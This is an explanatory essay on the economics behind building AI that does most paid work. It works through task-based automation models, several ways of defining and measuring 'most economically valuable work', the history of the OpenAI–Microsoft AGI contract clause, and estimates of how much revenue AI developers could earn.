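# Machines that do most economically valuable work: the economic incentive to build them and what would follow

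## The argument in steps and the economics needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of work people do. The economist Henry Thompson, in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses the term for a computer system as capable as humans at any task. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set a lower bar in its charter, requiring only that the system outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Many who expect companies to build AGI give an economic reason. Employers spend trillions of dollars a year on wages, so anyone who can supply the same work by machine stands to collect a share of that money, and this prospect draws in investment and researchers until the machine exists. Thompson says that the more tasks people can delegate to such systems, the stronger their incentive to create them.

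The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that a single universal machine, which can imitate any other when given the right program, would make it unnecessary to build different machines for different jobs. In his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson presented an "employment test" alongside Turing's better-known test of conversation, with a list of jobs ranging from dishwasher to marriage counsellor. By the 2020s the idea was part of company plans. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded a startup to enable "the full automation of the economy" (*Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, 2025). In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Pachocki, promised an automated AI researcher and a personal AGI for everyone, though they added that "entirely automating everything is not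 the future we want".

### An economy with three tasks

The argument is easier to follow in a small imaginary economy with illustrative figures. Its firms sell only contracts, 10,000 a year at $1,000 each. Each contract takes three tasks: negotiating the terms with both sides, drafting the text, and keeping the records so that anyone can find the document later. Sixty people negotiate and eighty draft, each earning $50,000 a year. Machines already keep the records, and the firms rent them for $3 million a year.

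A task is one unit of work within a job, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A real lawyer drafts, negotiates and does much else; the invented economy gives each person a single task to keep the sums short. Economists who study automation usually analyze work in terms of tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the example of a shirt, which requires design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. Either people or machines can do each of these. Older models treated technology as something that makes workers or machines better at everything at once. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that a robot instead adds to the list of tasks that machines can do.

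### The argument in five steps

1. Labour is expensive. The contract economy spends $7 million of its $10 million on it. For the real one, Barnett and colleagues give about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. To test this step one has to decide which work the claim covers, and then estimate how much of the money the builders of machines could earn.

2. A machine that does a task more cheaply than people do earns money for its owner. The contract firms pay $4 million a year for drafting, and they would gladly pay somebody $2 million for the same drafts. Whether this holds for real work depends on how much of it machines can do now, and on when it pays to hand them a complex task.

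3. One system that can learn many tasks earns more than many narrow ones. A drafting machine competes for $4 million of wages, and a system that could also learn to negotiate competes for all $7 million. It might also be cheaper to extend, since, as Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, argued, nobody would have to re-engineer it for each new job. Does the reward really favour one general system over a collection of specialised ones?

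4. So firms fund research towards such a system. Diminishing returns could weaken this step, if each further dollar of research buys less capability than the one before. So could anything besides demand that influences what companies build.

5. Once the system exists, it spreads through the economy. Here the questions are how automation moves from sector to sector, how much it adds to growth, what happens to wages and who receives the income. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, count growth, income distribution and the transition itself among nine "Grand Challenges" for research.

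A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. They might agree that the wages paid for human work create an enormous incentive to automate it, but expect many specialised products to do so rather than one general system. Or they might expect a general system to arrive on schedule, but think hospitals and building firms will take decades to adopt it.

### The wage bill and the labour share

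The wage bill is the total that employers pay to workers for a given set of work. In the contract economy it is 140 × $50,000, or $7 million. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, here $7 million out of $10 million, or 70%. The remaining 30% goes to the owners of the record-keeping machines. The two quantities are tied together by a simple identity, which Acemoglu and Restrepo use to organise their whole analysis:

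wage bill = value added × labour share

A firm's value added is its sales minus its purchases from other firms. The contract economy buys nothing from outside, so its value added equals its sales.

Now suppose a drafting machine comes on the market that does all the drafting for $2 million a year, ignoring for now the cost of checking its work. The firms automate drafting, which means they switch the task from human labour to machines. The eighty drafters lose their work and the wage bill falls to $3 million. If the price of a contract stays at $1,000, the labour share drops to 30% and the firms keep the $2 million they save. If competition pushes the price down to the firms' new cost of $800, value added shrinks to $8 million and the labour share is 37.5%.

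Workers as a group can still recover what they lost, because cheaper contracts may sell in larger numbers. By the identity, a wage bill of $7 million at a labour share of 37.5% requires value added of about $18.7 million. At $800 each, that means some 23,300 contracts, well over twice as many as before. The economy would then employ 140 people again, all of them negotiators. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this growth in demand for the remaining human tasks the productivity effect of automation, and the loss of the drafting jobs its displacement effect. In their model, automation always lowers the industry's labour share but can raise or lower the wage bill.

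### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Economists usually calculate it by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of income.

There is a shorter way to calculate the TFP gain in the contract economy. Before the switch, 10,000 contracts took $10 million worth of labour and machines. After it, they take $8 million worth, at unchanged wages and rents. Output per dollar of input, and therefore TFP, has risen by a quarter (10 ÷ 8 = 1.25). The whole gain comes from moving one task to a cheaper producer, since the negotiators work no faster and the record-keeping machines are no better.

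The size of the gain therefore depends on the saving, and the number of jobs a machine takes over is a poor guide to how much richer it makes the economy. A drafting machine that cost $3.9 million a year would displace the same eighty people but raise TFP by only 1% (10 ÷ 9.9).

### The elasticity of substitution

So far the drafts have only become cheaper. If a machine also makes them far more plentiful, it matters how well extra drafts can substitute for the other two tasks. The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), measures this. It is the percentage by which firms raise their use of one task relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. When σ is high, more of one task easily makes up for less of another, while a σ of zero means that the tasks are used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

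Suppose the machines multiply the number of drafts by *d* while negotiating and record-keeping stay as they are. Drafting accounted for 40% of costs at the start and the other two tasks for 60%. A three-task version of the production function in Acemoglu and Restrepo then gives

output, as a multiple of today's = (0.4 × d^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.6)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly one, the formula turns into d^0.4. When σ is zero, the scarcest task alone sets output.

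| σ | Output with ten times the drafts | Output with unlimited drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 2.16 | 7.72 |
| 1 | 2.51 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 3.48 | no ceiling |

When σ is below one, every task is essential, and output has a ceiling however many drafts the machines produce. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 makes that ceiling more than four times as high, although the two values give fairly similar results when drafts grow only tenfold. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 as their baseline for American industries. That figure comes from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which in their framework equals the elasticity between tasks. It may not be right for contracts, since drafts that nobody has negotiated are worth very little.

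A weak link is an essential task whose low output limits total output. In the contract economy with unlimited drafts, negotiating and record-keeping are the weak links. Jones and Tonetti, who build a growth model around the idea, use the term for any economy in which σ is below one. In such an economy, the tasks that people still do constrain output even after rapidly improving machines have taken over most tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an example from research. Computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

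### Can do, pays to use, in use

"AI can automate drafting" might mean that a machine can do the task, that using the machine is profitable, or that firms actually use it. People often confuse these claims, but the estimates for each can differ widely.

A drafter in the contract economy finishes 125 contracts in a year of 250 working days, so each contract takes two days and costs $400 in wages. A machine draft costs $200. Suppose the machine can do the task, in that its drafts are as good as a person's on average, but occasionally a draft contains a serious mistake, so somebody has to read every draft before a client signs. The cost of this reading is called the verification cost.

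The machine drafts routine and unusual contracts equally well, but it saves the firm money only on the routine ones, because they take less time to check. Half the contracts are routine. Checking one takes half a day and costs $100, which brings the total for the machine's draft to $300, compared with $400 for the drafter's. The other half are unusual, and checking one takes a day and a half and costs $300, because the checker has to go back over what the two sides agreed. That brings the total to $500, so the firm does better to keep its drafter for these.

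Suppose the economy has ten firms of equal size, and three have moved their routine drafting to the machine. The other seven could save money by doing the same, but perhaps their managers have not calculated the savings yet, or their insurer objects, or they have just retrained their staff on something else.

The share of the original $7 million wage bill that the machine has automated depends on what counts as automated. The machine can do drafting, which is $4 million of the bill, or 57%. It is worth using for routine drafting, which is $2 million, or 29%. Firms have actually handed over $0.6 million of work, or 9%. Estimating the first figure requires tests of the machine's output, the second requires a comparison of costs that includes checking, and the third requires records of what firms do. Many published estimates are of the same kind as the 57%. They measure exposure, the share of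 an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them.

Economic models differ in how many of these distinctions they keep. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that machines are the cheapest choice for every task they can do, and that firms always use them for those tasks, so all three claims become one. This simplification is reasonable for studying how automation affects the demand for labour, but it rules out any delay between machines becoming able to do a task and firms using them for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concentrates on whether automation pays, and describes the frontier of automation as a race between two costs. Compute, meaning the computing resources used to train and run AI systems, and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while limited human attention and delayed feedback on whether the work was right keep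 the cost of verifying it high. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, models machines gradually replacing human labour. The model's central distinction is between machines being technically able to replace labour and actually being adopted.

Companies can also automate work before machines can do it well. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention automated customer service, which has displaced human representatives even though most people consider it poor.

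## Deciding what counts as most economically valuable work

The drafting machine in the contract economy had automated 57%, 29% or 9% of the wage bill, depending on what "automated" meant. The phrase "most economically valuable work" can be interpreted in even more ways. Two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it does most economically valuable work, because one counts jobs and the other counts dollars, or because only one of them thinks roofing should be included. It is better to make these choices before looking at any particular machine, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever ones give the answer one expected.

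### Nilsson's employment test

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?* (2005), Nilsson proposed the employment test, which requires AI programs to be able to perform the jobs people ordinarily do. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can "acceptably" perform. The example jobs came from America's Job Bank, which Nilsson later described as a list of more than 1,500 jobs.

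Nilsson's test includes physical work. *Robo habilis*, a blog post from the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, reproduces his sample of 22 jobs. At least eight are mostly manual, including roofer's helper, small engine repairer and hand packer. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and he replied, "After all, humans do all of those things."

Humans do economically valuable jobs collectively, and no one person does all of them. In *What is AGI?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested agreeing on a list of economically important jobs and testing the machine with a vocational exam for each. For a commercial driver's licence, these would be the written and driving exams. Probably no single person could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. MIRI thought that many unusually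 skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that exams designed for people assume the test taker has basic features of human intelligence. An examiner does not check whether a learner driver can recognise a child in a Halloween costume, because every learner can. Davis also points out that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A dishwashing machine would fail an exam in scrubbing pans, but restaurants that use one need far fewer people to wash dishes.

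Nilsson's test counts whole jobs, but in the article's abstract he writes that human-level AI implies machines could do most of the *tasks* people perform for pay. A machine that did exactly half the tasks in every job on the list would score 50% by tasks and zero by jobs. Most of the systems now on sale look more like this machine than like one that does some jobs completely, so a judge who counts only whole jobs will record almost no progress until very late.

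In the same article, Nilsson also proposed that the employment test measure whether people have the *capability* to automate a job, even if nobody has done it. This is because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the making of buggy whips did, and it would be odd to fail a machine because nobody wants the product any more.

### The charter's definition, phrase by phrase

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition differs from Nilsson's test in several ways, although it sounds like a shorter version.

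A machine is autonomous to the extent that it works without people directing or checking it. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) treats autonomy separately from performance (how well a system does something) and generality (how many things it can do). A system can be excellent at its work and still need a supervisor. In the contract economy, checking the machine's drafts still takes a quarter of the drafters' old time on routine contracts and three quarters on unusual ones. OpenAI gave no cut-off for "highly" in "highly autonomous". If a judge allows people at most a tenth of their old time, the drafting machine counts as doing none of the economy's work, even though firms save money by using it on half their contracts.

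OpenAI's "outperform" is a higher standard than Nilsson's "acceptably". A machine that is as good as an employer's staff and costs half as much would not meet OpenAI's standard, but the employer would still switch to it, so the argument about incentives requires only equal quality at a lower price. OpenAI also did not specify which humans the system has to outperform. The average nurse is much easier to outperform than the best one, and most hospitals are choosing among nurses nearer the average.

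"Most" presumably means more than half, although some people who use the phrase have 95% in mind. If machines did 51% of all paid work, the remaining 49% could still employ a great many people and, where the elasticity of substitution is below one, could limit total output.

The simplest way to read "economically valuable work" is as work that somebody pays for. This would include looking after a child at a nursery but not a parent doing the same at home. It also means measuring value by pay, though many nurses would say their work is worth more than they earn. The definition does suit the question of why companies build AGI, because they can collect a share of wages only where someone pays them.

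### One machine, several scores

In a hypothetical town with 100 workers, ten are programmers who earn $150,000 a year, sixty are shop workers who earn $30,000, and thirty are nurses who earn $70,000. The programmers earn $1.5 million in total, the shop workers $1.8 million and the nurses $2.1 million, which adds up to $5.4 million. A machine that did all the programming and nothing else would do 10% of the town's jobs, but those jobs account for 28% of its wages (1.5 ÷ 5.4).

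Counting hours gives a different answer. If programmers work 45 hours a week, nurses 40 and shop workers 30, the town works 3,450 hours, of which programming takes up 450, or 13%. Nilsson's list gives a third answer because it contains each occupation once, so a geographer counts for as much as a retail salesperson, although shops employ far more people. Counted that way, the machine does one of the town's three occupations, or a third of its work.

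The table adds two other machines, one that does only shop work and one that does both programming and nursing.

| What the judge counts | Programming | Shop work | Programming and nursing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| Jobs | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Hours | 13% | 52% | 48% |
| Wages | 28% | 33% | 67% |

The machine for shop work does most of the town's work by jobs and by hours, but only a third by wages. The machine that programs and nurses does most of it by wages, but less than half by jobs. Which machine does most of the work therefore depends on the measure used.

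Whether to weight work by wages or by jobs depends on the question. A builder deciding what to automate cares about wages, because they limit how much customers could save. Replacing ten programmers is worth nearly as much as replacing sixty shop workers. A government that wants to know how many people may need new work should count jobs. Wages suit the rest of the incentive argument because it is about money, but newspaper readers are likely to mistake a share of wages for a share of people.

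Leaving out physical work changes the score again. Suppose half of the shop workers' work is physical, such as stacking shelves, and two thirds of the nurses' work is. Excluding it leaves $0.9 million of shop wages and $0.7 million of nursing wages, alongside the $1.5 million for programming. The programming machine now does 48% of the work that counts, up from 28%, although it hasn't improved. It can make sense to study office work separately, since software can do it without a robot. But a forecast that AI will soon do "most work" is a much weaker claim if it covers only work at a computer.

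Neither Nilsson nor OpenAI mentioned cost. Suppose the programming machine needs $200,000 worth of compute a year to replace each programmer. An employer who pays programmers $150,000 would not buy it, even if it outperformed them. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the Foresight Institute quotes, included a price in the long-run claim: machines would do almost all jobs "at a cost below human subsistence wages", or less than a person needs to live on. That is a far stricter condition than costing less than the going wage. Employers have an incentive to automate once a machine costs less than the going wage, including the cost of having people check its work.

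### The moving target

Automation also changes the work being counted, which the town example has so far left out. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024), the AI researcher Julian Togelius objects to an economic definition for this reason. He argues that once machines outperform people at some valuable kind of work, it becomes less valuable, and most people stop doing it and find other paid work. A thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined that few people would work in agriculture and many would be management consultants or rheumatologists. Togelius calls it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at the work they invent in response to it.

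Suppose competition brings the total price of programming in the town down to $50,000 a year, and the ten former programmers become privacy inspectors, a new job, at $100,000 each. The town now spends $4.95 million on all this work, and the machine's part of it is about 1%. The machine still does all the work that made up 28% of wages when it arrived, but its share has fallen because it made that work cheap and people moved into a job it cannot do. A judge who counts only the jobs people hold today would put its share at zero.

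By this measure, machines could never do most economically valuable work as long as people keep finding new things to sell. If we instead count the work people did in some distant year, machines passed the threshold long ago. In 1800 most people farmed, and in rich countries machines now do most of what they did. Yet nobody calls the tractor AGI, since it is not very autonomous and cannot spin or weave, which other machines took over. Conversely, Togelius argues that a language model sent back to the distant past could not milk a cow or harvest wheat, and that the economy of the time could support only a few advisers.

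The usual way to keep the target fixed is to choose a base year, list the tasks people did for pay in that year (say, 2025) and what each task paid, and measure what share of that list machines can do. Statisticians do something similar when they measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every year. In the town, the programming machine would keep its score of 28% whatever the programmers did next. If it later learned nursing, its score would rise to 67%.

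A list of work fixed at a recent base year is useful for judging investors' incentive, because the wage bill of 2025 is a reasonable guide to the money that investors of the late 2020s hope to collect. The same list is less useful for predicting whether people will still have paid work afterwards. A machine could do everything on the 2025 list while most people earned a living from work that is not on it.

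Much of the disagreement with Togelius is about whether new work will be as hard for future machines as it was for past ones. When farm workers moved to factories, tractors could not do the factory work. A system that could learn any job as quickly as a person could also do the new jobs, and Togelius's historical examples all involve machines that could not learn this way. His objection is therefore strong against a definition that covers only "most" of the work of one period, but weaker against AGI defined as a system that can do the full range of work people do, including work they have yet to invent.

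Even then, new supporting tasks may appear for people. José Hernández-Orallo, another AI researcher writing for the OECD, observes that when machines seem to have taken over a whole task, people usually pick up subsidiary tasks that keep the system running, as workers once oiled and repaired machines. He also describes how machine learning turned looking after a handful of clients into managing massive portfolios of them, with software talking to the customers. People still had a part in the work, but the task had changed. *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* accepts that labour has moved into new tasks in the past, but raises the worry that this could stop in an economy with billions or trillions of AGIs. History cannot settle whether it will, because no past machine was both general and so easy to copy.

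### When money depended on the definition

The vagueness of the charter's definition did little harm while it was only a statement of purpose, but OpenAI then put the definition into a contract. It had licensed its technology to Microsoft in 2019, and under what the programmer Simon Willison calls a "weird clause", Microsoft's commercial rights to that technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's wording is the same except that it uses the plural "systems". The change to the singular seems to exclude a hundred specialised programs that do most work between them,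 which the charter's definition might cover.

In December 2024, The Information reported on a later agreement, made in 2023, under which OpenAI and Microsoft would recognise AGI only once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. According to The Decoder's summary of the same reporting, this profit threshold was added to the requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, though commentators often describe it as replacing the old definition.

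The $100 billion profit threshold is about a six-hundredth of the world's annual wages, which Barnett and colleagues estimate at roughly $60 trillion. It was also a total that OpenAI could accumulate over many years. A profit threshold is easier to check than a share of all work, but it measures the builder's position in the market rather than how much work its machines can do. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular product that does only a small part of human work. It might also build a machine that does nearly everything and earn much less, if rivals sold equally good machines and competition brought prices down to cost.

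In October 2025, OpenAI announced another method in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not name the experts or explain how they would decide. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 in either case. OpenAI therefore stood to save money at Microsoft's expense if the panel verified AGI early.

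By then leaders at both companies had expressed doubts about treating AGI as a single event. The Decoder quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, calling it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim an AGI milestone for itself. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. That view may be accurate, but it is hard to write into a contract, because a contract needs a date on which the payments stop.

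The companies kept the clause for a few more months, insisting in a joint statement of February 2026, which Willison also quotes, that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms on its own blog. The announcement does not contain the term AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the companies had dropped the clause.

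The day before, OpenAI had published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It mentions AGI twice without defining it, while the much shorter charter mentions it twelve times. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift away from AGI as a "holy grail" and towards economic and political questions, such as who benefits from automation. The charter remains on OpenAI's website with its old definition, so the company has not formally withdrawn it.

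On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that they could reasonably see it as the first AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), published by Axios, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term.

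Brockman's remark is weak evidence that machines do most economically valuable work. Six months earlier, while the agreement of October 2025 was still in force, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel of experts, with large payments at stake. In September 2026 the remark cost OpenAI nothing under its contract with Microsoft. The newsletter Tech Trenches noted that the launch materials neither showed how Astra met the charter's definition nor included OpenAI's own test of paid tasks from 44 occupations. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) reported for *Fortune* that Brockman also said AGI had arrived in bits and pieces instead of in one big moment. Forlini paraphrased OpenAI's old definition as a system that does "all" economically valuable work as well as humans or better. The charter uses "most" and "outperform", so under the paraphrase a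 machine must do more of the work but only has to match humans at it.

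## Estimating how much the builders could earn

Companies that sell shares usually tell investors how large their market is, and AI companies give very large figures. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would probably claim a market of over $30 trillion. Mechanize's figure is $60 trillion a year. Its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu reached it by adding up all the world's wages, though he said the company would start with white-collar work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for 'Automation of All Work'* (2025).

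Anyone selling machines to do the work could earn far less than the wage bill, though it is a sensible starting point for an estimate.

### Checking the wage bill

Barnett and colleagues put American pay at about $18 trillion a year. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis counted about $15 trillion in employee pay in 2024, including employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance. Wages and salaries alone came to a little over $12 trillion. Neither figure includes the self-employed, whose business income was about $2 trillion, so a generous total from official figures is around $17 trillion.

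The labour share offers another check. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses official data in which labour received an average of 65% of the income of American private business between 1950 and 2023. The share has fallen since the middle of the twentieth century, and the simulations that Jones presented in May 2026 start with 38.2% of income going to capital and 61.8% to labour. In an American economy of about $29 trillion, labour's share would be about $18 trillion. This check is rough because it applies a share measured for businesses to governments and households too.

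The International Labour Organization estimated that labour received 52.4% of world income in 2024. World output was about $110 trillion, so labour income was about $58 trillion. Much of this is the estimated labour income of self-employed farmers and street traders, rather than wages. Still, Mechanize's two figures are about the right size.

Pay is very unevenly spread across countries. The United States has about 170 million of the world's 3.5 billion workers, but they receive 30% of the $60 trillion. Average pay is therefore about $106,000 there and under $13,000 elsewhere. A machine that could replace one worker for $20,000 a year would save most American employers money but would be too expensive for most employers elsewhere.

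### From wages to revenue

In the contract economy, a machine draft saves a firm $400 in wages but costs $100 to check if the contract is routine and $300 if it is unusual. The firm will therefore pay at most $300 for a draft of a routine contract and $100 for a draft of an unusual one.

Suppose first that only one company sells the machine, must charge the same price for every draft, and spends $40 on compute for each one. At just under $300, it sells 5,000 drafts, all of them routine, and earns revenue of $1.5 million. At just under $100, it sells all 10,000 but earns only $1 million and has higher running costs. It will choose the higher price and leave the unusual contracts to people. Even without competitors, it collects only 37.5% of the $4 million that firms used to spend on drafting.

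Then a second company starts selling an equally good machine. Each seller can win the other's customers by charging a little less, and this remains worthwhile until the price nears the running cost of $40. Machines now do all the drafting, but the sellers' combined revenue is only $400,000, a tenth of the old wage bill, and nearly all of it pays for compute. The contract firms save $1.6 million a year after paying for checking. If they also compete with one another, their clients will end up with most of this saving.

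The same steps work for the world's wages. Suppose office work accounts for half of the $60 trillion and machines can profitably do 40% of that work. That is 20% of all wages, or $12 trillion. If the price is a tenth of the wage cost, as in the contract economy with two sellers, revenue is $1.2 trillion a year. The remaining $10.8 trillion goes to the buyers and their customers, less whatever they spend on checking.

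All of these percentages are illustrations, and small changes in them matter a great deal. The table shows yearly revenue for other choices.

| Share of world wages that machines replace | Price 2% of wage cost | Price 10% | Price 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.06 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 20% | $0.24 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $6 trillion |
| 50% | $0.6 trillion | $3 trillion | $15 trillion |

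The largest figure in the table is 250 times the smallest. Price matters at least as much as how much work machines will be able to do (the rows), which is the subject of most public argument. A company that automated half of all work at 2% of the wage cost would have less revenue than one that automated a twentieth of it at half the wage cost.

The table also assumes that customers buy the same amount of work. At a tenth of the old price they would probably buy more, including work that nobody does today, such as a legal review of every email a company sends. If they bought three times as much, the $1.2 trillion would become $3.6 trillion. Revenue could therefore exceed the wage bill, but at these prices only if demand grew enormously. On the other hand, displaced workers may accept lower pay, which would reduce the price that a machine has to beat.

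### What happens to the price

How far prices fall depends largely on how soon other companies can offer something as good. Open-weight models make this easier because their developers publish them for anyone to download. Any firm with suitable computers can then run one and sell access without paying to train it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI was then charging $60 for the same amount from o1, a model of broadly similar ability.

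But cheap alternatives have not stopped the leading companies from raising their revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, even though customers could have used open-weight models for much less. Many of them evidently think a better model is worth the extra money. This is reasonable when mistakes are expensive, because a model that needs less checking can save more than it costs. But a builder can charge a high price only while it stays ahead, so it has to keep paying to improve its models.

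### How much innovators have kept in the past

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations as extra profit. They initially captured about 7%, and competition reduced that share by about a fifth each year. Almost all the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

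Nordhaus's 2.2% is profit as a share of the total gain to society, so multiplying it by the wage bill would not give the builders' revenue. In the illustration above, the total gain is roughly $11 trillion a year, and 2.2% of that is about $240 billion. This would be an enormous profit for an industry, so the builders would still have an incentive even though they kept only a small part of the value they created.

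It is hard to know whether 2.2% is a good guide to AI. It is an average over a whole economy, including many inventions that were easy to copy, and some companies kept a far larger share. AI developers might keep more if only a few of them can afford the necessary compute, or less if open-weight models stay close behind the best ones.

The history of computers gives another reason to doubt that doing more work brings in proportionately more money. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and has since dropped to 3.0%. Jones explains that computers are everywhere, but each unit of computing earns very little because "rapid price declines dominate." One would expect this if the elasticity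 of substitution is below one, since making a task abundant then lowers the share of income spent on it.

The 3% figure measures the return to everyone who owns computers, including banks and supermarkets, rather than the sales of the companies that make them. It fell slowly because, although prices collapsed, people bought so much more computing that total spending roughly kept up with the economy for decades. A similar history for AI would give its builders a large and lasting business, though one far smaller than $60 trillion.

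AI could do better than computers did if it keeps moving into new tasks. Jones and Tonetti describe earlier work by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu in which two forces pull in opposite directions: automating more tasks raises the share of income that goes to machines, while improving the machines lowers it. To see how these might balance, suppose that machines take over another 2% of today's world wage bill every year. Builders charge half the wage cost for newly automated work, and the price of all automated work then falls by 30% a year. After ten years, machines do 20% of the work and builders collect about $1.9 trillion a year. After twenty years machines do 40%, but revenue has barely risen, to $2.0 trillion. Nearly all of the money comes from work automated in the last few years. (These numbers are invented too, and they again hold the amount of work fixed.)

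### What the companies earn now

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, gave outsiders their first detailed look at the finances of a leading AI developer. An amended version reported revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

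Anthropic also reported a "run rate" of about $81 billion a year at the end of October, up from the $47 billion that Fortune (2026) gave for May. A run rate is what a company would earn in a year if its latest sales continued. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, so one busy month can raise the figure considerably. Multiplying the third quarter's revenue by four gives a lower figure, $68 billion.

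OpenAI has published less. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. That is too old to compare with Anthropic's figure from October.

Anthropic's $81 billion is about 0.14% of the world's wages, or a fifteenth of the $1.2 trillion in the illustration. It is already above the smallest figure in the table. But it doesn't measure the value of automated labour, because some customers use Claude to help people who still have their jobs, and others use it for things they would never have paid a person to do.

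Revenue projections depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. If that pace continued, Anthropic alone would reach $1.2 trillion a year in less than two years. At 10% a quarter, which would still be fast for most companies, it would take about seven and a half years. Anthropic warns that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that growth had already slowed in the third quarter but expects it to pick up again in the fourth.

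Profits are much less impressive than revenue so far. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge linked mainly to the changing value of notes that convert into shares.

### What they have promised to spend

By its amended filing in November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Some of the contracts require it to pay even if it uses less computing than planned,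 so it has in effect bet that its revenue will keep growing.

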